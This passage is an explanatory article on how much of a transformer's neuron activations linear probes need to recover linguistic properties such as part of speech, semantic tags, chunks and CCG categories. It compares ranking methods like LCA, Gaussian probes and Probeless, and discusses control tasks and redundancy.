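# Which linguistic properties concentrate in few transformer neurons and which spread across many

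## What does it mean for a property to sit in few neurons or in many?

A language model such as BERT turns each word of a text into a long list of numbers, and a simple classifier can recover a good deal of grammar from that list. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers measured how much of the list the classifier needs: about 4 to 5 percent for a word's suffix, part of speech or semantic tag (a category such as person or place), about 10 percent for phrase boundaries, and 15 percent or more for labels that describe a word's role in the syntax of its sentence. Semantic tags needed about as little of the list as parts of speech, which makes sense because the tags classify single words rather than describe what a sentence means.

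The models in those studies are small by present standards. BERT's base version has 110 million parameters, whereas the models in related work from 2025 and 2026 have between 1 and 9 billion. The percentages may be different in larger models.

### How a word becomes 9,984 numbers

BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a transformer, a neural network that processes all the words of a text together. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. For each token, it adds up three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position, and which of the two input segments it belongs to. In the base version, the sum is a vector of 768 numbers, which then passes through twelve layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from the other tokens' vectors, and a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector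 separately. Each layer outputs 768 numbers per token.

A word therefore has thirteen vectors, one from the embedding and one from each of the twelve layers. Only the layer outputs depend on the neighbouring words. The neuron studies join all thirteen vectors into one, which has 9,984 numbers (13 × 768). If the tokeniser splits a word into pieces, the studies use the vectors of the last piece.

Each of the 9,984 positions counts as one neuron. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) defines the term this way, although the value at each position comes from an entire transformer layer rather than a single artificial nerve cell. Some neurons have a role that a person can recognise. For example, neuron 193 in layer 1 of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, takes positive values on superlatives such as "biggest" and "deadliest" (Durrani,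 Dalvi and Sajjad, 2022, *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*). Most neurons have no such clear role. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), distinguishes "focused" neurons, which represent a concept alone, from "group" neurons, which do so only in combination. A count of neurons can include both.

"Neuron" also has a second meaning, which makes percentages hard to compare across papers. Inside each layer of BERT-base, the feed-forward network (MLP) widens the vector from 768 to 3,072 values before narrowing it again. Many papers use "neuron" only for these hidden units. BERT-base has 36,864 of them, and none are among the 9,984. For example, *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) finds MLP neurons for phrases and sentences in six large models and reports their highest proportion as 11 percent in Llama 2 and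 4.5 percent in Llama 3.1. These are shares of hidden units, so they can't be compared directly with the 10 percent for phrase boundaries in BERT. Other papers use "unit" or "feature" where the BERT studies use "neuron".

### Five models and what they learned to predict

ELMo, the oldest model in this literature, uses recurrent networks rather than a transformer. Peters, Neumann and colleagues introduced it in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018). Its recurrent networks process a sentence word by word in both directions. One direction learns to predict each word from all the words before it, and the other from all the words after it. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018), Peters, Neumann and colleagues kept this objective but replaced the recurrent networks with six transformer layers in each direction, producing a model called Transformer-ELMo.

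BERT learns to predict words from the text on both sides of them. Its training procedure selects 15 percent of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask symbol, and has the model predict the originals. The model also learns to tell whether the second of two text segments followed the first in the source. RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) has the same architecture and masked-word task but drops the segment task. It trained for longer, on more than 160 gigabytes of text compared with BERT's 16, with a new choice of masked words each time a sentence was repeated.

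XLNet (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) avoids the mask symbol, which never occurs in real text. It predicts words one after another, as ELMo does, but in random orders, such as the fifth word, then the second, then the seventh. The words keep their true positions, and only the prediction order changes. Over many such orders, the model learns to predict each word using context from both sides.

The base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet each have 9,984 neurons, so comparing them holds size constant while training varies. ELMo has 3,072 and Transformer-ELMo has 7,168. Ten percent of the neurons is about a thousand in BERT but about three hundred in ELMo, so a model that uses a smaller percentage of its neurons does not necessarily use fewer neurons.

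### The probe

The classifier that recovers a label from these numbers is known as a probe. Researchers run sentences with known labels through the language model, record the activations, and train the probe to predict the labels. The language model itself stays fixed throughout. The probes in this work are linear: for every label *t* there is a list of weights *θ<sub>t</sub>*, one weight per neuron, and for a word with activations *z* the probe computes

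P(*t* | *z*) = exp(*θ<sub>t</sub>* · *z*) / Σ<sub>*t′*</sub> exp(*θ<sub>t′</sub>* · *z*)

and picks the label with the highest probability. Such a probe can only add up weighted evidence. It cannot work out a parse of its own from raw word identities, so a high score suggests that the label was already there, in an accessible form, in the activations. The simplicity has a practical use as well, because the size of a weight gives a rough measure of how much a neuron matters for a label, and researchers rank neurons on that basis.

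To count the neurons a property needs, researchers first measure the accuracy of a probe that uses all neurons. For parts of speech in BERT, Durrani and colleagues found this to be 96.04 percent. They then trained a new probe on only the top-ranked neurons and added more until its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the full probe's. (The later study by Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad allowed a full point.) The studies report the number of neurons needed to get this close. A property is *localised* if a probe can predict it from few neurons and *distributed* if the probe needs many. There is no agreed threshold between the two, and the terms make most sense for comparing properties in the same model.

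### Six tasks on one sentence

Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad illustrate their six tasks with the sentence "Musharraf meets Vajpayee in the city of Islamabad". The table gives the sentence's labels for each task, with the tasks ordered from left to right roughly by how much of the sentence a label depends on.

| Word | Suffix | Part of speech | Semantic tag | Chunk | CCG category | Dependency relation |
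|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musharraf | – | NNP | PER | B-NP | `NP` | subject of "meets" |
| meets | -s | VBZ | ENS | B-VP | `((S\NP)/PP)/NP` | – |
| Vajpayee | – | NNP | PER | B-NP | `NP` | object of "meets" |
| in | – | IN | REL | B-PP | `PP/NP` | case marker of "city" |
| the | – | DT | DEF | B-NP | `NP/N` | determiner of "city" |
| city | – | NN | REL | I-NP | `N` | oblique modifier of "meets" |
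| of | – | IN | REL | B-PP | `(NP\NP)/NP` | case marker of "Islamabad" |
| Islamabad | – | NNP | GEO | B-NP | `NP` | nominal modifier of "city" |

Predicting the suffix requires only the form of the word. Predicting the part of speech also requires a little context, because "meets" is a third-person verb here (VBZ) but would be a plural noun in "track meets."

Semantic tagging also labels individual words. The two politicians are persons (PER), Islamabad is a place (GEO), "the" marks something definite (DEF), and "meets" is an event in the simple present (ENS). Context can affect the label, since some names belong to both people and places, but each label still applies to one word. If the two politicians changed places in the sentence, every name would keep its tag. The task therefore doesn't cover who met whom, which most people would count as part of the meaning. When a paper in this literature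 concludes that "semantics" needs few neurons, it has shown this only for word categories.

Chunking divides the sentence into simple phrases. B marks the word that begins a phrase, and I marks a word that continues one, so "city" is I-NP only because "the" has already begun the noun phrase. Chunking labels routinely depend on the neighbouring words.

Labels in combinatory categorial grammar, or CCG, are considerably more detailed. They show what a word combines with and what the combination yields, with a forward slash for material to the right and a backslash for material to the left. "Meets" combines with a noun phrase on the right, then a prepositional phrase on the right, then a noun phrase on the left to form a sentence. (The table leaves out a feature that marks the sentence as declarative.) The prepositions "in" and "of" have identical labels in every earlier column, but their CCG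 categories differ because "in the city" completes the verb's pattern while "of Islamabad" modifies a noun phrase. Choosing the correct category requires knowing how the sentence fits together, so Durrani and colleagues describe the task, called supertagging, as almost equivalent to parsing.

Dependency labelling names the grammatical link between two words. It is the only column in which Musharraf and Vajpayee get different labels, subject and object. Unlike the probes for the other five columns, this probe receives the joined activations of two linked words and only has to name the relation between them. This is easier than full parsing, which also requires finding out which words are linked, and it is a reason not to read much into small differences between the neuron counts for dependency labels and for CCG.

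### Three claims behind "localised"

"Verbs are localised in neuron A" could mean that A is enough to identify verbs, that only A carries this information, or that the model relies on A. Suppose that neurons A and B both take the value 1 on verbs and 0 on all other words, and that the model's later layers use only B. Then only the first claim is true. A probe can identify every verb from A alone, but it could do the same from B, and setting A to zero would not change the model's output.

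The evidence for sufficiency is good. The counting procedure tests for it, and small sets of neurons passed in every model that the BERT-era studies examined. More recent evidence comes from Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026). *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* trained probes on six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters to tell grammatical sentences from sentences with random insertions, deletions or shuffled words. A probe using only 0.01 percent of the neurons, about ten, still worked well on a standard test of grammaticality. Parts of speech took 400 or so neurons in BERT, but the tasks are hardly comparable. The grammaticality probe makes one yes-or-no decision per sentence, whereas a part-of-speech probe must choose among dozens of labels for every word.

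Neurons outside the selected set usually carry information about the property too. Researchers test this by training a fresh probe on those other neurons, and the probe usually succeeds. In BERT, Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad reached 95.92 percent accuracy on parts of speech with the top-ranked 5 percent of neurons, 94.12 percent with a random 5 percent, and 93.20 percent with the bottom-ranked 5 percent. Wang and colleagues also found that random sets of neurons performed fairly well, although the advantage of the selected neurons grew as the sets shrank.

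The literature tends to use "distributed" for two different situations, and sometimes for a third. In the first, each neuron holds a small part of the information, so a probe needs many of them. In the second, which is better called redundancy, many small groups of neurons each hold nearly all of the information. A probe using a small random sample of neurons should fail in the first case but succeed in the second. In the third, the top neurons come from many layers instead of a few. A property can be both localised and redundant, and the figures for parts of speech suggest that part of speech is both.

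A probe cannot show whether a model relies on particular neurons, because the probe is added from outside and the model never uses its output. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad make the same point and say that work on individual neurons, including their own, leaves the question largely unanswered. Answering it requires changing the neurons while the model is running and observing the effect. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) did this in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, using seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they set 1 percent of the layer outputs to zero. The models' accuracy in preferring grammatical to ungrammatical sentences fell by 7.61 percent on average, compared with 1.68 percent when the neurons were chosen at random. This is evidence that the models rely on the selected neurons, though the drop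 ranged from 0.76 percent in one model to 20.91 percent in another. However, the researchers selected these neurons without a probe, by comparing the size of activations on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so the neurons that a probe ranks highest for parts of speech or chunks may not matter to the model in the same way.

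## How do researchers find the neurons that carry a property?

The surest way to find the smallest sufficient set of neurons would be to train a probe on every possible set, but even one layer has too many sets to test. A layer of BERT has 768 neurons and therefore 2<sup>768</sup> subsets, which, as Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) note in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, is far more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. The general problem is also NP-hard, and no known algorithm always finds the best subset in a reasonable time.

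To reduce computation, researchers can search greedily. They train a probe on each neuron alone and keep the best neuron, then train a probe on every pair that includes it, and so on. Finding 50 neurons in one layer this way takes 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes. (Stańczak and colleagues report 37,893, which is the total for 51 neurons.) Finding 400 among the 9,984 neurons of all BERT's layers would take about 3.9 million. Researchers therefore avoid retraining and use a score that is faster to compute, such as a neuron's weight in a single trained probe or the difference between its average values on nouns and on verbs. The resulting rankings are approximate and vary with the score used.

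### Linguistic Correlation Analysis

Most of the BERT-era counts come from Linguistic Correlation Analysis (LCA), which ranks neurons by their weights in a linear probe. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues introduced it in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018). They applied it to recurrent networks, mainly translation models whose encoders had 2,000 neurons, and trained their probes on 20,000 automatically tagged sentences. Durrani and colleagues applied LCA to BERT, XLNet and the two ELMo models in 2020, and Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad later added RoBERTa and multilingual models.

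Training the probe means finding the weights *θ* that minimise

L(*θ*) = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log P(*t<sub>i</sub>* | *z<sub>i</sub>*) + *λ*<sub>1</sub> Σ|*θ*| + *λ*<sub>2</sub> Σ*θ*²

The first term is large when the probe gives a low probability to a word's correct label *t<sub>i</sub>*. The other two terms penalise large weights. The L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, the L2 penalty adds up their squares, and the constants *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> set the strength of each. Statisticians call the combination of the two penalties an elastic net.

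The choice of penalty affects which neurons look important. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same value, and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on that value to recognise verbs. It could put all the weight on A or give each neuron 0.5. Both options produce the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, since 1 + 0 and 0.5 + 0.5 both equal 1. But the L2 penalty is 1² + 0² = 1 when A has all the weight, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 when the neurons share it.

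With L1 alone, training can leave A near the top of the ranking and B at the bottom, although they carry the same information. With L2, both neurons receive equal weights and enter the ranking together, so the selected set contains one neuron more than the probe needs. Because A and B split the weight, a third neuron with a weight of 0.8 would rank below A with L1 but above both with L2. Real neurons are rarely exact copies, but many are strongly correlated, and the penalties affect them in the same way, though less strongly. Dalvi and colleagues combined the penalties because they expected a network to contain both single specialised neurons and groups that work together.

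### Ranking the neurons by hand

Once the probe is trained, LCA ranks the neurons separately for each label by absolute weight. It then takes neurons from the top of the list until they cover a given share of the label's weight mass, which is the sum of all its absolute weights. A small example with four neurons and two labels shows the procedure.

| Absolute weight | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
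|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Verb | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Each label has a weight mass of 10. Neuron 1 holds 60 percent of the mass for "noun", and neuron 3 holds 50 percent of the mass for "verb", so these two enter the ranking first when the share to cover is 50 percent. At 80 percent, neuron 2 is added for "noun" (6 + 2 = 8) and neuron 4 for "verb" (5 + 3 = 8). The actual algorithm starts at a very small share and raises it in small steps. With steps of one percentage point, neuron 4 would enter at 51 percent and neuron 2 at 61.

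Because LCA uses a separate total for each label, a label's best neuron enters the ranking early even if all of that label's weights are small. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad compared LCA with a ranking by raw weight size, keeping 20 percent of BERT's neurons and setting the rest to zero. On parts of speech, the probe scored 90.16 percent with the LCA ranking and 67.89 percent with the raw one. On semantic tags and chunks, the raw ranking did worse than a random choice of neurons.

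The same feature can make the first batch of neurons large for tasks with many labels, because every label contributes at least its best neuron at the start. The algorithm does not order the neurons within a batch. Part-of-speech tagging has 44 labels in these experiments, but CCG supertagging has 1,272, so its first batch could be very large. The number of labels can't fully explain the neuron counts, though, since chunking has only 22 labels and needed more neurons than part-of-speech tagging.

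For single labels such as "noun", researchers can count neurons directly from the sorted weights. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that make up the first 25 percent of a label's weight mass. This count differs from the minimal neuron set of a whole task because it involves no test of whether those neurons suffice.

### Choosing the penalties

Dalvi and colleagues set the penalties by hand, trying a grid of values on English parts of speech to find settings that kept the probe accurate. Without penalties, the probe was 94.01 percent accurate. An L1 penalty of 0.01 cut this to 47.73 percent because it forced too many weights to zero, while an L2 penalty of the same size lowered accuracy by less than three points. The researchers used 0.00001 for both penalties in all their experiments.

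Durrani and colleagues found the manual choice cumbersome and error-prone, and replaced it with a search that gives each pair of penalties a score:

S(*λ*<sub>1</sub>, *λ*<sub>2</sub>) = *α*(*A<sub>t</sub>* − *A<sub>b</sub>*) − *β*(*A<sub>z</sub>* − *A<sub>l</sub>*)

Here *A<sub>t</sub>* is the probe's accuracy when it keeps only the top 20 percent of neurons and the rest are zero, and *A<sub>b</sub>* is its accuracy with only the bottom 20 percent. *A<sub>l</sub>* is the accuracy of the penalised probe with all neurons, and *A<sub>z</sub>* is that of a probe trained without penalties. Both *α* and *β* are 0.5. The score rises when the top neurons do much better than the bottom ones, and falls when the penalties make the probe less accurate. (The pseudocode in the later paper retrains the probe on the top and bottom neurons before measuring *A<sub>t</sub>* and *A<sub>b</sub>*, but the text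 of both papers describes zeroing.)

In practice, the first part of the score far outweighs the second. For parts of speech in BERT, the published accuracies are 90.16 percent with the top neurons and 16.86 percent with the bottom ones, so the first part contributes 36.65 points. If the penalties reduce accuracy by a full point, that lowers the score by only half a point. The search therefore mostly favors penalties that concentrate the probe's weight in a fifth of the neurons. This makes the ranking clear, but it also means that some of the concentration comes from how researchers train the probe.

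The search also chose very different penalties for different tasks. In BERT, parts of speech and semantic tags received an L1 penalty of 0.001 and an L2 penalty of 0.01. The penalties for CCG supertagging were 0.00001 and 0.000001, which are 100 and 10,000 times weaker, respectively. CCG supertagging, which needed the most neurons, therefore had the least pressure to concentrate its weights. This may explain part of the difference in neuron counts, but probably not all of it. In Transformer-ELMo, the search chose identical penalties for parts of speech, semantic tags and chunks, yet the selected sets still contained 6, 10 and 12 percent of the neurons, respectively.

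### Growing the set

Once the penalties and the ranking are fixed, researchers lastly retrain the probe on more and more of the top neurons until its accuracy is close enough to the full probe's. They add 1 percent of the neurons at a time, about a hundred in BERT, so a reported minimum of 400 means that 300 were too few. Searching for the penalties and growing the set took 12 hours on average per task and model on a single graphics card.

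The result is the smallest set of neurons that is sufficient under one particular ranking. A better ranking would very likely reach the same accuracy with fewer neurons, because the steps are coarse and many neurons are correlated, so the published counts are best read as upper limits.

### A probe that needs no retraining

Weights are an indirect measure of importance. Besides the problem of duplicates, a weight depends on the scale of its neuron's values. If one neuron ranges from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 1, the first needs only a tenth of the weight to influence the prediction equally, so it can rank lower despite being just as important. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, raised such objections to ranking by weight and proposed ranking neurons by how well a probe performs with them. To keep the computation manageable,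 they needed a probe that they could train once and apply to any subset of neurons.

Their solution is to fit a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution to the activations for each value of a grammatical attribute. For English tense there is one Gaussian for past-tense verbs and one for present-tense verbs. Each has a mean *μ<sub>v</sub>* for every neuron and a covariance matrix *Σ<sub>v</sub>*, which records how the neurons vary together. For a new word with activations *h*, the probability of value *v* follows from Bayes' rule:

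P(*v* | *h*) = p(*v*) N(*h*; *μ<sub>v</sub>*, *Σ<sub>v</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*v′*</sub> p(*v′*) N(*h*; *μ<sub>v′</sub>*, *Σ<sub>v′</sub>*)

where p(*v*) is the frequency of the value and N is the density of the Gaussian. A past-tense reading wins if the activations lie where past-tense verbs are common and present-tense verbs are rare.

To get a Gaussian for a subset of the neurons, researchers can delete the entries for the other neurons from the full Gaussian's mean and covariance matrix. If the past-tense Gaussian has the means (2, −1, 4) for three neurons, the Gaussian for neurons 1 and 3 has the means (2, 4), and its covariance matrix is the old one without the second row and column. Because this requires no retraining, the greedy search needs one fit and many quick evaluations instead of 37,175 linear probes. At each step, the search adds the neuron that most raises the probability of the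 correct labels on held-out words.

Unlike LCA, this search picks neurons that add new information and skips near-copies of those already in the set. In the final layer of multilingual BERT, across 36 languages, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that about 35 of the 768 neurons were enough on average to capture most of the information the probe could extract about an attribute. This figure cannot be compared directly with the LCA counts, which are based on a margin below full-probe accuracy rather than a measure of information.

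The method depends on the activations being roughly Gaussian, and some are not. In fastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found a pair of neurons that were informative about grammatical number in Portuguese but that the Gaussian probe had not favoured. They found the pair only by fitting a different kind of distribution. Neurons that fit the Gaussian poorly can also worsen the whole probe's estimates. Adding a neuron can never reduce the true amount of information in a set of neurons, yet the probe's estimate began to fall after a certain number had been added. The researchers therefore reported the best estimate for any subset of the neurons chosen so far, which gives a lower limit on the true amount but does not recover neurons that the search missed.

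Stańczak and colleagues removed the Gaussian assumption. They train one linear probe, but at every training step they draw random subsets of neurons and set all other neurons to zero. The probe's weights therefore have to work for many different subsets. In mathematical terms, the subset *C* is a hidden variable, and the probability of a label *t* is an average over all subsets:

P(*t* | *h*) = Σ<sub>*C*</sub> P(*t* | *C*, *h*) p(*C*)

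The sum has too many terms to compute, so the training procedure approximates it with five sampled subsets at a time. One version samples each neuron independently, and another first draws the size of the subset and then its members. After training, the greedy search can run as it does for the Gaussian probe. On 29 combinations of language and attribute in multilingual BERT, both versions generally extracted more information from a given set of neurons than either the Gaussian probe or the linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues. The version that draws the size first did slightly better than the other.

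The older linear probe is the special case of this framework in which every training step uses all the neurons, so the probe is never trained with neurons missing. If its accuracy falls sharply when researchers set most of its input to zero, part of the drop may come from this gap in training rather than from lost information.

### Ranking without a probe

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed a much simpler ranking, which they called Probeless. For each label *z*, it takes the average activation vector *q*(*z*) of all words with that label. The scores of the neurons are then

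*r* = Σ<sub>*z*, *z′*</sub> |*q*(*z*) − *q*(*z′*)|

where the sum runs over pairs of labels and the absolute value applies to each neuron separately. If a neuron averages 0.2 on singular nouns and 0.9 on plural nouns, its score is 0.7. If an attribute has three values and the neuron averages 0, 1 and 3 on them, the differences are 1, 3 and 2, and the score is 6. (Counting every pair in both directions doubles all the scores and leaves the ranking unchanged.)

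This method only requires averaging and sorting, so it is very fast, and there are no penalties to choose. But a neuron whose values vary widely can have a large difference between its averages for singular and plural nouns even when the two sets of values overlap almost completely. The formula also scores each neuron separately, so two identical neurons always get the same score and appear next to each other in the ranking. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected their agreement neurons in a similar way, applying the basic idea to models with billions of parameters.

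### Has the probe only memorised the words?

A probe can reach high accuracy on parts of speech without using any grammar that the model has encoded. If the activations reveal that the current word is "walk", the probe can learn that "walk" is usually a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this with a control task. They give each distinct word a fixed random label, drawn with the same overall frequencies as the real labels, so "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs. A probe can only learn these labels word by word, because they have nothing to do with grammar. A good probe should have high selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

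Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers while reaching similar accuracy on parts of speech. This is one reason researchers use linear probes in neuron studies. Another is that they need the probe's weights to rank neurons.

The published selectivity figures still imply a surprising amount of memorisation. With all of BERT's neurons, the part-of-speech probe of Durrani and colleagues had an accuracy of 96.04 percent and a selectivity of 14.45 points, so its accuracy on random labels must have been about 82 percent. With only the top 400 neurons, accuracy on real parts of speech hardly changed but selectivity rose to 31.68 points, which puts accuracy on random labels at about 64 percent.

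Durrani and colleagues take the rise in selectivity as a sign that their selection works, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because any set of 400 neurons would leave the probe less room to memorise. A probe for 44 labels has about 439,000 weights when it uses all neurons and 17,600 when it uses 400. Testing the ranking would require comparing the selectivity of the top neurons with that of random neurons, and the published figures cover only the top neurons and the full set. Memorisation is still a less likely explanation for the small sets, because the probe keeps its accuracy on the real task when its capacity to memorise shrinks.

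The control task itself is also open to objection, because low selectivity may partly reflect how easily a probe can identify the word that an activation represents. The task's random labels depend on word identity, and activations carry information about it. The usual reading of selectivity assumes that activations contain nothing that helps predict these labels, so that any accuracy on them comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. It predicted random part-of-speech labels with 74.48 percent accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By the usual reading, this would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

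Researchers still use selectivity despite this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the same method to part-of-speech data in African languages, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents it as the standard check on probe accuracy. Researchers have also adapted it to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether an intermediate state from a chain of reasoning would help the model reach a correct answer. The probes could have relied on a state's position in the chain, so one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control. Which shortcut a control task rules out therefore depends on how researchers construct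 the random labels, and a control for word identity does not test for other shortcuts.

### How far the rankings agree

If several methods with different weaknesses pick the same neurons, those neurons are more likely to be informative. Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 of 768 neurons picked by LCA, the Gaussian ranking and Probeless in multilingual BERT, using 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. Two random lists of this length share 13 neurons on average, and three share between one and two. The three methods' lists overlapped more than this in all 156 combinations, and those from LCA and Probeless usually overlapped most.

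They also tested each ranking with the same linear probe, since a good probe can hide a poor ranking. The Gaussian ranking gave higher accuracy than the probe's own LCA ranking for small sets of neurons, but lower accuracy for large sets. This fits how the Gaussian search works. It considers every neuron for the first place, but each further step leaves more combinations unexamined, and it tends to skip informative neurons whose activations are not Gaussian. Probeless was the most consistent across languages. Its top 100 neurons for number in Spanish and in French shared 70 neurons, whereas the Gaussian ranking was rarely that consistent.

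*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader comparison, applying six methods to BERT, RoBERTa and the multilingual XLM-R. The methods are LCA, the Gaussian ranking, Probeless, a linear probe with only the L1 penalty, another with only the L2 penalty, and IoU, which measures how often a neuron's high values coincide with words of a given class. The paper compares the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in layers 1, 6 and 12.

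Only the best pairs of ranking methods share over 60 percent of their top neurons, although the abstract reports this overlap for the methods in general. For parts of speech in BERT, LCA and Probeless overlapped by as much as 66 percent, and LCA and the L1 probe by as much as 64. The L2 probe overlapped with other methods by at most 29 percent, and the Gaussian ranking overlapped little with any of them. Fan and colleagues also computed an average score for each method, dividing the number of neurons that two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two equally long lists with half their neurons in common would score 0.33. Probeless had the highest average at 0.27, followed by LCA at 0.26. The Gaussian ranking averaged 0.09, compared with 0.02 for a random ranking.

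LCA and the L1 probe differ only by the L2 term, so the match between them is not very informative. The match between LCA and Probeless is more informative, because LCA uses trained weights and Probeless only averages. The low figure for the L2 probe fits the example with neurons A and B, since the top of the ranking can fill up with members of the same group if many correlated neurons share a weight. Agreement also depended on the layer. For LCA it dropped sharply between layers 6 and 12 of BERT, which Fan and colleagues attribute to stronger correlations among neurons in the last layers.

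However, agreement with other methods is a questionable way to judge a ranking. When Fan and colleagues trained a linear probe on the top 50 neurons of each ranking, the L2 ranking had the highest accuracy, at 97 percent, although it was among those that agreed least with the rest. Probeless scored 94 percent. Fan and colleagues distrust the accuracy test because it favours rankings that come from a similar probe, and because even 100 random neurons reached 92 percent. But they acknowledge that voting is also biased, since several similar methods can outvote a different one, and a method that found an entirely different set of good neurons would get a low score. Such sets very probably exist in BERT because it has so much redundancy, so two rankings can disagree even when both have found good neurons.

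Agreement on the top 50 neurons of one layer also doesn't show much about the sets of 500 or 1,000 neurons from all layers used in the LCA counts. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad compared LCA and Probeless at that scale by training new probes on equally large sets from each. For parts of speech in BERT, the scores differed by less than half a point. For chunking, LCA reached 94.99 percent and Probeless only 90.36, less than the 92.57 percent they got with a random set of that size. This is probably because Probeless has no way to avoid picking redundant neurons. Its top thousand may repeat much of the same information, while a random thousand cover more of what a probe needs to find phrase boundaries.

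## How many neurons does each kind of property need?

In BERT and XLNet, a probe needs about 400 of the 9,984 neurons to predict either parts of speech or semantic tags, about 1,000 for chunks, and about 1,500 for CCG categories. Durrani and colleagues obtained these counts using a half-point margin, and also repeated the count with a two-point margin.

Two other studies used the same ranking method, Linguistic Correlation Analysis, but allowed different losses of accuracy. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2023) allowed a loss of one point. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues studied how much of BERT and XLNet is dispensable. They accepted any set of neurons that kept 97 percent of the full probe's accuracy, which allows a loss of almost three points on these tasks.

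| Margin | Model | All neurons | Parts of speech | Semantic tags | Chunks | CCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | BERT | 9,984 | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 1,000 (10%) | 1,500 (15%) |
| 0.5 points | XLNet | 9,984 | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 1,000 (10%) | 1,500 (15%) |
| 0.5 points | Transformer-ELMo | 7,168 | 430 (6%) | 716 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 2,365 (33%) |
| 0.5 points | ELMo | 3,072 | 368 (12%) | 307 (10%) | 983 (32%) | 1,014 (33%) |
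| 1 point | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | 9,984 | 499 (5%) | 499 (5%) | 999 (10%) | about 1,500 (15%) |
| 2 points | BERT | 9,984 | 250 (2.5%) | 250 (2.5%) | 600 (6%) | 698 (7%) |
| 2 points | XLNet | 9,984 | 250 (2.5%) | 400 (4%) | 600 (6%) | 734 (7.4%) |
| 2 points | Transformer-ELMo | 7,168 | 215 (3%) | 286 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 716 (10%) |
| 2 points | ELMo | 3,072 | 153 (5%) | 307 (10%) | 614 (20%) | 675 (22%) |
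| 97% of full accuracy | BERT | 9,984 | 290 (2.9%) | 330 (3.3%) | 750 (7.5%) | 330 (3.3%) |
| 97% of full accuracy | XLNet | 9,984 | 280 (2.8%) | 290 (2.9%) | 660 (6.6%) | 690 (6.9%) |

In every row, chunks need more neurons than either word-level task, and about two to four times as many as parts of speech. Semantic tags mostly need about as many neurons as parts of speech. The main exception is Transformer-ELMo, which needs 716 neurons for semantic tags and 430 for parts of speech at the strictest margin. Durrani and colleagues suggest that this model spreads word meaning over more neurons.

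At the strictest margin, all four models need between 368 and 430 neurons for parts of speech and between 860 and 1,000 for chunks. The percentages vary more because the models differ in size. For parts of speech, ELMo needs 368 neurons, or 12 percent of its total, while BERT needs 400, which is only 4 percent because BERT has more than three times as many neurons. "About 400 neurons" is therefore a better summary than "4 percent", since the percentage would shrink in a larger model even if the count stayed near 400.

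Some entries are rough. The 2023 count for parts of speech is higher than the 2020 count even though its margin is looser, so 5 percent is probably a round number above the minimum needed. With the 250 neurons for parts of speech in BERT, the test score drops 2.34 points, slightly more than the margin allows.

The 2023 study also gives 15 percent for dependency labelling in English, German and French. This probe reads two words at once, so it has 19,968 inputs. It is unclear whether the 15 percent refers to these inputs or to the 9,984 neurons of one word, so the set could have about 3,000 members or about 1,500. For suffixes, Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad show which layers the top neurons come from but give no minimal set. The figure of 4 to 5 percent is therefore well supported for parts of speech and semantic tags, but only plausible for suffixes.

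### One grammatical attribute at a time

A part-of-speech tag can combine several attributes. The tag for "meets", for example, marks a verb, the present tense, the third person and the singular. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues counted neurons for one attribute at a time. Across their 36 languages, the average was about 35 neurons in multilingual BERT but only about 10 in fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector.

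Their measure was information rather than accuracy. Without the activations, there is some uncertainty about whether a verb is past or present, and the score is the share of this uncertainty that the neurons remove:

score = 1 − H(*V* | *h*) / H(*V*)

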